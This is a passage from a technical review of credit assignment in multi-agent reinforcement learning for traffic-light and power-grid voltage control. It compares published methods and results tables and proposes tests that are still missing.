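*CoordLight* (Zhang, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends IPPO in two main ways. It describes traffic in more detail, including the queue, the vehicles entering and leaving, and the distance from the end of the queue to the nearest moving vehicle. It also adds a network that learns how much attention to give each neighbour's state and action.

CoordLight's reward also differs from SocialLight's in that it penalises each light for the queues on its incoming and outgoing lanes. Since U's outgoing lane is D's incoming lane, U's reward includes the queue on that lane but not the queues on D's other approaches. This resembles Le and Ta's selection of rewards, except that the road layout, rather than a learned graph, determines what each reward includes.

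The table shows average travel times in seconds for seven sets of traffic data. Max-pressure is an established rule that chooses the green phase by comparing the number of vehicles on incoming and outgoing lanes.

| Network (intersections) | Fixed timing | Max-pressure | SocialLight | CoordLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jinan 1 (12) | 346 | 274 | 218 | 199 |
| Jinan 2 (12) | 290 | 245 | 212 | 198 |
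| Jinan 3 (12) | 317 | 246 | 210 | 191 |
| Hangzhou 1 (16) | 432 | 289 | 255 | 248 |
| Hangzhou 2 (16) | 359 | 349 | 289 | 251 |
| New York 1 (196) | 1,507 | 1,180 | 772 | 748 |
| New York 2 (196) | 1,660 | 1,536 | 1,107 | 1,039 |

An improved max-pressure rule, which also considers approaching vehicles, did better than the standard one. CoordLight's travel times were still 11% to 29% shorter than the improved rule's on the six datasets with results for both. On Hangzhou 1, CoordLight only tied with DenseLight, another learning method.

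These comparisons favour the learning methods in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues trained a separate policy for each dataset and tested it on the same pattern of demand, while max-pressure needs no training. Their significance tests compare ten test episodes per method, not separate training runs.

On the New York data, Zhang and colleagues also gave CoordLight's new traffic description to SocialLight and IPPO, and both improved. Better inputs could therefore explain part of CoordLight's lead over SocialLight, so the lead does not isolate the effect of better credit assignment.

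Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing their method's credit signal when they removed the part of the critic that processes neighbours' actions. Training on Hangzhou 2 became slower and less stable, and overall performance fell. However, they show this only as learning curves for one dataset, and the reduced critic was also smaller. The result supports including neighbours' actions, but SocialLight's comparison gives a better idea of how much credit assignment can matter.

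### Whether lights are independent until queues spill back

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward Dependency Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* that traffic lights affect each other only in heavy traffic, when spill-back occurs and a queue grows long enough to block the junction upstream. Without spill-back, they claim, independent learning is equivalent to training all the lights together. If so, a city could train the lights separately except in heavy traffic.

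The proof assumes that each light's next state and reward depend only on that light's own state and action. The conclusion follows from this assumption, but a lack of spill-back does not make the assumption true, because cars that leave U still arrive at D. At 50 kilometres per hour, they cover the 300 metres between the two junctions in the study's experiment in about 22 seconds.

In the two-light table, spill-back accounts for only the one point that U loses when it releases into D's red light. Without that loss, D's action would no longer affect U, but D would still lose 8 points if U released while D held. That release would leave the team 3 points worse off, yet U's local reward would still favour it. The upstream light therefore affects the downstream one even without spill-back, which only adds an effect in the other direction.

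Zhang and colleagues use their claim to decide which parts of a shared value network to train. Some weights connect each light's inputs to that light's own values, and the rest connect the two lights. The algorithm updates all the weights during spill-back and only each light's own weights otherwise. In their analysis of why the method works and converges, they give the opposite rule, updating only each light's own weights during spill-back, so the analysis does not support the algorithm as written.

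The experiment covered two intersections and four levels of spill-back. At the highest level, after 600 episodes, the new method's reward was about −18,000, against −21,000 for independent Q-learning and −22,000 for an actor-critic method. Zhang and colleagues report that the new method also did better without spill-back, even though independent learning can reach the same optimum in that case under their theory. That advantage would have to come from faster learning or some other difference between the methods.

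The more modest idea that dependence changes with congestion is sound. A designer could measure the effect separately in each direction, at several traffic levels, before deciding to train any lights alone.

### Changes in demand and missing sensors

MA2C's large advantage from 2019 nearly disappeared in a later test with more varied traffic. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control*, by Pei, Borger and colleagues (2026), describes the test. They trained four methods on a 5 × 5 grid with 11 traffic patterns, such as mainly north–south or heading for the centre. They then trained the lights further while another learning program kept choosing mixtures of these patterns that caused long waits. The table shows the average number of queued vehicles.

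| Method | After ordinary training | After further training on difficult demand |
|---|---|---|
| Independent actor-critic | 114.98 | 109.03 |
| MA2C | 112.90 | 94.94 |
| PPO | 94.51 | 16.71 |
| Independent Q-learning | 159.64 | 104.15 |

After ordinary training, MA2C's queues were only 2% shorter than those of the independent actor-critic learners, and PPO did better than both. Further training on difficult demand reduced PPO's queues by 82%, far more than the difference between any two methods beforehand. But it also more than doubled the total amount of training, and Pei and colleagues compare the lights before and after it, so the gain could come from the extra training as well as from the difficult demand. A comparison with lights given an equally long period of further ordinary training would show how much the difficult demand contributed.

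Broken sensors can also erase the benefit of learning. In *HALight*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated broken sensors by setting all readings from randomly chosen lanes to zero for an hour of traffic, so those lanes looked empty. They tested several methods on two road networks in Hangzhou whose junctions have different layouts.

On the smaller road network, with nine junctions and heavy traffic, fixed timing gave an average travel time of 212 seconds. Q-learning with one neural network shared by all the lights gave an average of 190 seconds when every sensor worked, but 228 seconds when data was missing from 10% of lanes and 288 seconds at 20%. At 30% it failed to learn a stable policy. Fixed timing uses no sensors, so its result stayed the same.

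HALight gives each junction its own policy and lets neighbouring junctions exchange messages. Every light learns from the whole system's undivided reward, and the lights update in turn, as in HAPPO. Hu and colleagues report that HALight beat the other methods in traffic efficiency and convergence. Their convergence proof requires full observation, so only the simulations support it when lanes are missing from the observations.

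## What has been measured in power grids and other large networks

In a power grid, a change at one point shifts the voltage at many others almost at once, whereas a change at one traffic light affects the next junction only when the cars get there. Active voltage control keeps these voltages within safe limits by continually adjusting devices such as the inverters that connect rooftop solar panels to the grid.

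### How solar inverters affect each other

An inverter can supply or absorb reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks*, approximate the voltage drop along a line to a customer with solar panels as

Δv = [r(p_load − p_solar) + x(q_load − q_solar)] / v.

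Here p is active power (the kind that does useful work), q is reactive power, v is the customer's voltage, and r and x are the line's resistance and reactance. At midday the panels may produce more than the customer uses, which makes the drop negative and raises the customer's voltage above the substation's. The inverter can lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, which makes q_solar negative. But the energy lost in the line grows with the square of q_load − q_solar, so keeping the voltage safe often wastes power.

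Suppose a line runs from a substation to inverter A and then to inverter B, and each unit of reactive power flowing through a section of the line changes the voltage across that section by 0.01 of the normal voltage. When A absorbs one unit, both inverters' voltages fall by 0.01. When B absorbs one unit, the power flows through both sections, so A's voltage falls by 0.01 and B's by 0.02. An inverter on a separate line from the substation would affect neither voltage, because the substation holds its own voltage constant.

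In this approximation, A changes B's voltage exactly as much as B changes A's. Traffic is more one-sided, since U can change D's reward by 8 points but D can change U's by only 1. Credit methods also can't make use of travel time in the grid, because an action can reach every other agent within one step. Le and Ta's method, for example, uses travel time to drop the rewards that come before an action can have reached another agent.

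Influence still fades with distance on most grids, as Wang, Feng and colleagues (2022) note in *Stabilizing Voltage in Power Distribution Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Transformer*. How quickly it fades depends on the lines that two inverters share, so a designer has to calculate or measure the rate for each grid. In *Transformer-Based Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions*, Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) say that one of the main limitations of existing methods for large networks is that they rely on assumptions of this kind of decay.

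### The voltage-control benchmark

Wang, Xu and colleagues built a simulator with three power networks, in which each agent controls one solar inverter. The networks' buses are the points where lines, customers or generators connect.

| Network | Agents | Regions | Loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 buses | 6 | 4 | 32 |
| 141 buses | 22 | 9 | 84 |
| 322 buses | 38 | 22 | 337 |

Every three minutes, each agent chooses how much of its inverter's available reactive power to supply or absorb. It sees only the measurements from its own region. The simulator uses three years of recorded Portuguese electricity demand and Belgian solar output, and each training episode covers half a day.

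All agents receive the same team reward:

r = −(average voltage penalty over all buses) − 0.1 × (average reactive power used).

The experiments tested three voltage penalties. L1 is the distance from the normal voltage, L2 is the square of that distance, and the bowl-shaped penalty is nearly flat close to the normal voltage and steep outside the safe range.

The main test score is the controllable rate, the share of time steps in which every bus stays within 5% of its normal voltage. If one bus on the largest network goes from 4% to 6% above normal, the whole step counts as a failure, but the L1 penalty lowers the reward by only 0.02/322, or about 0.00006. This reward therefore gives an agent little incentive to correct the last few unsafe buses.

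### Where explicit credit helped and where it failed

The table shows results for the 322-bus network after training with the L1 penalty. The researchers drew test episodes at random from the data, ten for each learning method and 100 for each conventional one, so the results are not specific to one season.

| Method | Controllable rate (%) | Buses out of range (%) | Power loss (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
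| No control | 32.1 | 18.2 | 0.038 |
| Droop control | 99.4 | 0.0 | 0.061 |
| Optimal power flow | 86.8 | 5.0 | 0.057 |
| MADDPG | 77.7 | 2.3 | 0.070 |
| MATD3 | 64.8 | 3.2 | 0.078 |
| COMA | 56.6 | 4.7 | 0.091 |
| MAPPO | 40.0 | 9.8 | 0.102 |
| IPPO | 39.1 | 9.3 | 0.103 |
| IDDPG | 36.7 | 6.1 | 0.109 |
| SQDDPG | 29.6 | 11.7 | 0.117 |

Droop control is a simple local rule under which an inverter absorbs more reactive power the further its own voltage is above normal, and supplies reactive power when the voltage is low. Optimal power flow is a central calculation that uses a full model of the grid. Wang, Xu and colleagues think it did worse here because the network was too large for the calculation to work properly. MATD3 is a version of MADDPG that uses two critics to reduce overestimation. IDDPG trains each agent separately.

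SQDDPG, which estimates Shapley values, had a lower controllable rate than no control at all, but it left fewer buses out of range (11.7% instead of 18.2%). The controllable rate doesn't reflect this reduction because a step with one unsafe bus counts the same as a step with a hundred. Most of the unsafe voltages were too low without control, but nearly all were too high with SQDDPG, so the agents had overcorrected.

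The two explicit credit methods did much better on the smaller networks. With the same L1 penalty, COMA had the highest controllable rate of any learning method on the 33-bus network (97.0%), and SQDDPG had the highest on the 141-bus network (96.0%). In each case, the method wasted more power than the learning methods with the closest rates, and droop control reached 100% on both networks. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that COMA and SQDDPG scale poorly to many agents.

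That conclusion is plausible, especially for SQDDPG, which sampled ten groups of teammates per estimate. With 38 agents, there are about 137 billion possible groups. COMA's baseline couldn't average over all of an inverter's actions because they are continuous, so the researchers averaged over ten sampled actions instead, which adds some noise but no bias.

But the methods also differ in ways unrelated to credit assignment. COMA, MAPPO and IPPO learn only from recent data, while the other learning methods reuse old steps from a replay memory. Among these three, COMA beat MAPPO and IPPO by more than 16 points, which is mildly encouraging for explicit credit assignment because neither MAPPO nor IPPO divides the team reward. The comparison is still imperfect, because COMA updated its policies every 60 steps and the other two only once per episode.

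The choice of voltage penalty mattered at least as much as the choice of algorithm. Switching from an L1 to an L2 penalty raised the controllable rate from 36.7% to 65.9% for IDDPG and from 29.6% to 44.0% for SQDDPG, but lowered it from 56.6% to 51.1% for COMA. By comparison, COMA and MATD3 differ by only 8 points in the table.

It would also be wrong to describe MADDPG and MATD3 as having no credit assignment. They change each policy in the direction

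∇μᵢ(oᵢ) · ∂Q(s, a)/∂aᵢ,

where μᵢ(oᵢ) is the action that agent i's policy chooses from its observation. The second factor is the effect on the team's value of a small change in agent i's action while all other actions stay fixed. Subtracting COMA's baseline from Q would not change this slope, because the baseline doesn't depend on the action agent i took. With continuous actions, an ordinary central critic therefore already separates one agent's effect from the others', if it is accurate. The table compares different ways of estimating credit more than it compares credit with no credit.

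All the learning methods performed much worse than droop control on the largest network. On one summer day, the learned controller let the voltage at a difficult bus leave the safe range between 10:00 and 14:00, while droop control kept it safe. On a winter day when the voltage was already safe without control, the learned controller pushed it down towards the lower limit and wasted power. Droop control reacts much faster than once every three minutes, which is an advantage unrelated to credit assignment.

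### Better representations and safety constraints

Wang, Feng and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty on large networks to credit assignment. To address it, they built a central critic that models the relationships between agents with a transformer, a neural network that learns how much weight to give each part of its input. They also gave each agent a transformer policy that uses a map of the connections in its region, and trained the policy to predict how many of the region's voltages were unsafe.

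On the 322-bus network, adding the full method to MATD3 raised its average controllable rate over the four seasons from 70.2% to 94.3%, and adding it to MADDPG raised the rate from 86.1% to 92.4%. Replacing the transformer critic with an ordinary one made performance worse, so better modelling of the other agents probably helped. But without the extra prediction task, the transformer version of MADDPG did little better than the original. That task concerns the state of the grid and does not measure any agent's contribution, so most of the gain seems to come from better representations.

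*Temporal Prototype-Aware Learning for Active Voltage Control on Power Distribution Networks* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced TPA, which adds information about time. It gives each agent a record of its recent reactive power, a label for the season and 24 learned patterns that represent typical conditions during the year. The table shows the paper's results for the 322-bus network, with "T-" marking the transformer versions from 2022.

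| Method | Controllable rate in one-day tests (%) | Over a whole year (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| COMA | 83.3 | 81.6 |
| MADDPG | 86.0 | 85.5 |
| MATD3 | 87.4 | 85.7 |
| T-MADDPG | 91.1 | 88.2 |
| T-MATD3 | 93.5 | 90.4 |
| TPA-MADDPG | 95.3 | 92.2 |
| TPA-MATD3 | 92.5 | 93.4 |

COMA scored 83.3% here and 56.6% in 2021 on the same network. The transformer raised MATD3's score by 24 points in the 2022 study but only 6 points in the 2024 study, mainly because MATD3 without the transformer did better in 2024. Scores from different papers on this benchmark therefore can't be compared directly. The choice of test days may explain part of the variation, since COMA's controllable rate in the 2024 study was 70.3% in summer and 96.9% in winter.

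Removing the record of recent reactive power hurt performance much more than removing the season label, and adding the label to T-MADDPG made that method worse, so knowing the season was not the main source of TPA's improvement. On the 141-bus network, TPA-MADDPG matched MATD3's controllable rate of 98.7% in one-day tests but used about a third less reactive power.

Using less reactive power does not always reduce losses. In Wang, Feng and colleagues' tests on the 141-bus network in summer, T-MADDPG used less than half as much reactive power as MADDPG and kept voltages within safe limits far more often, but the network lost more power (1.10 MW against 0.91 MW). The reward penalises reactive power as a proxy for total losses, which are hard to measure on a real grid. Even a method that assigned credit for this reward perfectly would therefore not show exactly how much energy each agent saved.

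Qu, Ma and Wu (2024), in *Safety Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Active Voltage Control*, changed the objective instead. Their method, MA-DELC, trains one critic to predict future reactive power use and another to predict future voltage violations. The policy minimises a weighted sum of the two, and the weight on violations rises whenever a separate network predicts that violations in the current step will exceed a limit. When Qu, Ma and Wu used the long-term critic to set the weight, it underestimated violations, and the agents lost control again late in training.

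MA-DELC reached controllable rates of about 100%, 100% and 90% on the three networks, compared with about 92%, 90% and 75% for MADDPG. A safety cost of 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise worked on the smallest network but failed on the other two. Qu, Ma and Wu got better results by reducing the cost of a violation to 0.5 when at least 90% of the buses were safe, so the agents could learn from partial progress. All agents still learned from the same team-wide costs.

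The gains from 2022 to 2024 therefore came mainly from better representations and from objectives that match the safety requirement more closely. No study held these fixed and changed only the credit signal, so better credit assignment might still help. The main comparisons in all three studies included only learning methods, so it is unclear whether any of these methods now performs as well as droop control.

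### Work from 2025 and 2026

In *Distributed Reinforcement Learning using Local Smart Meter Data for Voltage Regulation* (2025), each agent controls a household's energy storage using data from that household's smart meter. Agents trained independently, without accounting for each other, tended to charge or discharge too much, or to rely on more storage than the grid needed.

The example of the two inverters shows why. Suppose B's voltage is 7% above normal and has to fall to 5% above. Trained alone, A learns to absorb two units and B learns to absorb one. Each has learned to make the whole correction, so together they lower B's voltage by 4 percentage points instead of 2 and waste power.

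Other recent work avoids credit assignment by using a single learning agent. In one task from *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of power-system simulations, one agent observes an entire 33-bus network and controls six flexible loads on it. A controller like this would be a useful baseline for small networks because it doesn't need to divide credit between agents.

*Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines a single reinforcement-learning agent with a language model. The language model uses regional forecasts to schedule slow mechanical equipment, such as transformers with adjustable voltage settings, a day ahead. During the day, the learning agent controls all the inverters using accurate local measurements. Yang and colleagues report better voltage control and faster training, and attribute this partly to the language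 model's existing knowledge, such as the fact that raising the transformer setting helps when voltages are low. A reinforcement-learning agent has to learn this from a single reward number.

### Hundreds of agents with local information

*A Scalable Network-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2023) identifies central critics as the main obstacle to controlling large numbers of generators, because these critics take in every agent's observations and actions. Ma, Li and colleagues avoid central training altogether in *Efficient and scalable reinforcement learning for large-scale network control* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024).

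Their method builds on the approach in *Scalable Model-based Policy Optimization* (2022), in which agents communicate only with their neighbours. According to Peking University's 2024 account of the work, each agent does the following:

1. It learns a model that predicts how its own part of the network will change.
2. It exchanges predictions with its neighbours.
3. It uses many short simulated sequences to estimate values for its neighbourhood and improve its policy.

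Short sequences limit the build-up of errors. If each predicted step has a 5% chance of being badly wrong, a 20-step sequence has a 64% chance of containing at least one such error, compared with 14% for a three-step sequence.

The researchers tested the method on traffic signals and power grids, and the university says it scales to networks with hundreds of agents. Each traffic signal receives information only from adjacent intersections. The argument is that this can be enough because congestion elsewhere in the city eventually reaches those intersections. The argument is stronger for power grids, since the voltage at a bus already reflects what every inverter is doing. Droop control, which uses only the local voltage, supports this.

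The university reports high performance, low communication overhead and low power losses, but not how much performance drops because the agents use only local information. Measuring the drop would require training the same method with information from direct neighbours, from a wider area and from the whole network, and comparing the results.

*Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multiagent Networked Systems*, the journal version of the work by Qu, Wierman and Li, also applies their error bound for truncated critics to the trained policy. As the neighbourhood grows, the policy comes exponentially closer to a point where small changes bring no further improvement. The theory gives this rate but not the minutes of delay or megawatts of loss caused by the missing information, and it assumes that agents interact locally. Ma and colleagues use a more general network model because real systems often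 break such assumptions, and they prove that their policy gradients stay close to the true ones.

### Missing tests

The benchmark's controllable rates all come from simulation. On a real grid, the operator may not know the electrical properties of every line, and sensor readings contain errors. Yang and colleagues note that operators also have to follow rules, such as a daily limit on transformer adjustments, and sometimes work around equipment that is faulty or under maintenance. A field trial could begin with the agents only recommending settings while the grid keeps using droop control.

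These studies also do not check whether the credit assigned to agents matches the physics of the grid, although the benchmark makes this unusually easy. The agents set the inverters' reactive power anew at every step, and their actions do not affect the recorded demand and sunshine. An action therefore has almost no lasting physical effect unless it overloads the network and ends the episode, though it can still influence later steps by changing what the agents observe.

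A tester can find an inverter's true immediate effect by changing its setting slightly, holding the others fixed and solving the grid equations again. Testing every inverter on the largest network this way takes 38 extra solutions per time step. Each result should agree with the slope of the critic that trains the inverter's policy. If the signs differ, the agent is learning to move its voltage the wrong way. One-step difference rewards, which can miss delayed effects in other tasks, would also be nearly exact here.

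The high discount factor used in 2021 may have contributed to the poor results of COMA and SQDDPG with 38 agents. With γ = 0.99, the critics had to estimate rewards over roughly the next 100 steps, or five hours, although most of an action's effect occurs immediately. Changes in weather and demand account for much of the later reward, which adds noise to the estimates. Training both methods with a much lower discount factor would show whether this noise affected their results.

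The published controllable rates also do not cover failed agents or broken communication links. Wang, Feng and colleagues' policies rely on a map of the grid that would be wrong after a line was disconnected, and Ma and colleagues' agents rely on messages from their neighbours. Li, Mao and colleagues included the same three networks in their robustness study, but they tested noisy observations and actions, not inverters that stop responding. Ding and Pournaras argue that credit assignment matters partly because it affects whether agents learn to recover together after a disruption. A test of this would disconnect inverters and block messages during an episode, then measure how long the voltages take to return to the safe range. It should also include droop control, because droop control needs no messages and each inverter can keep working when its neighbours fail.
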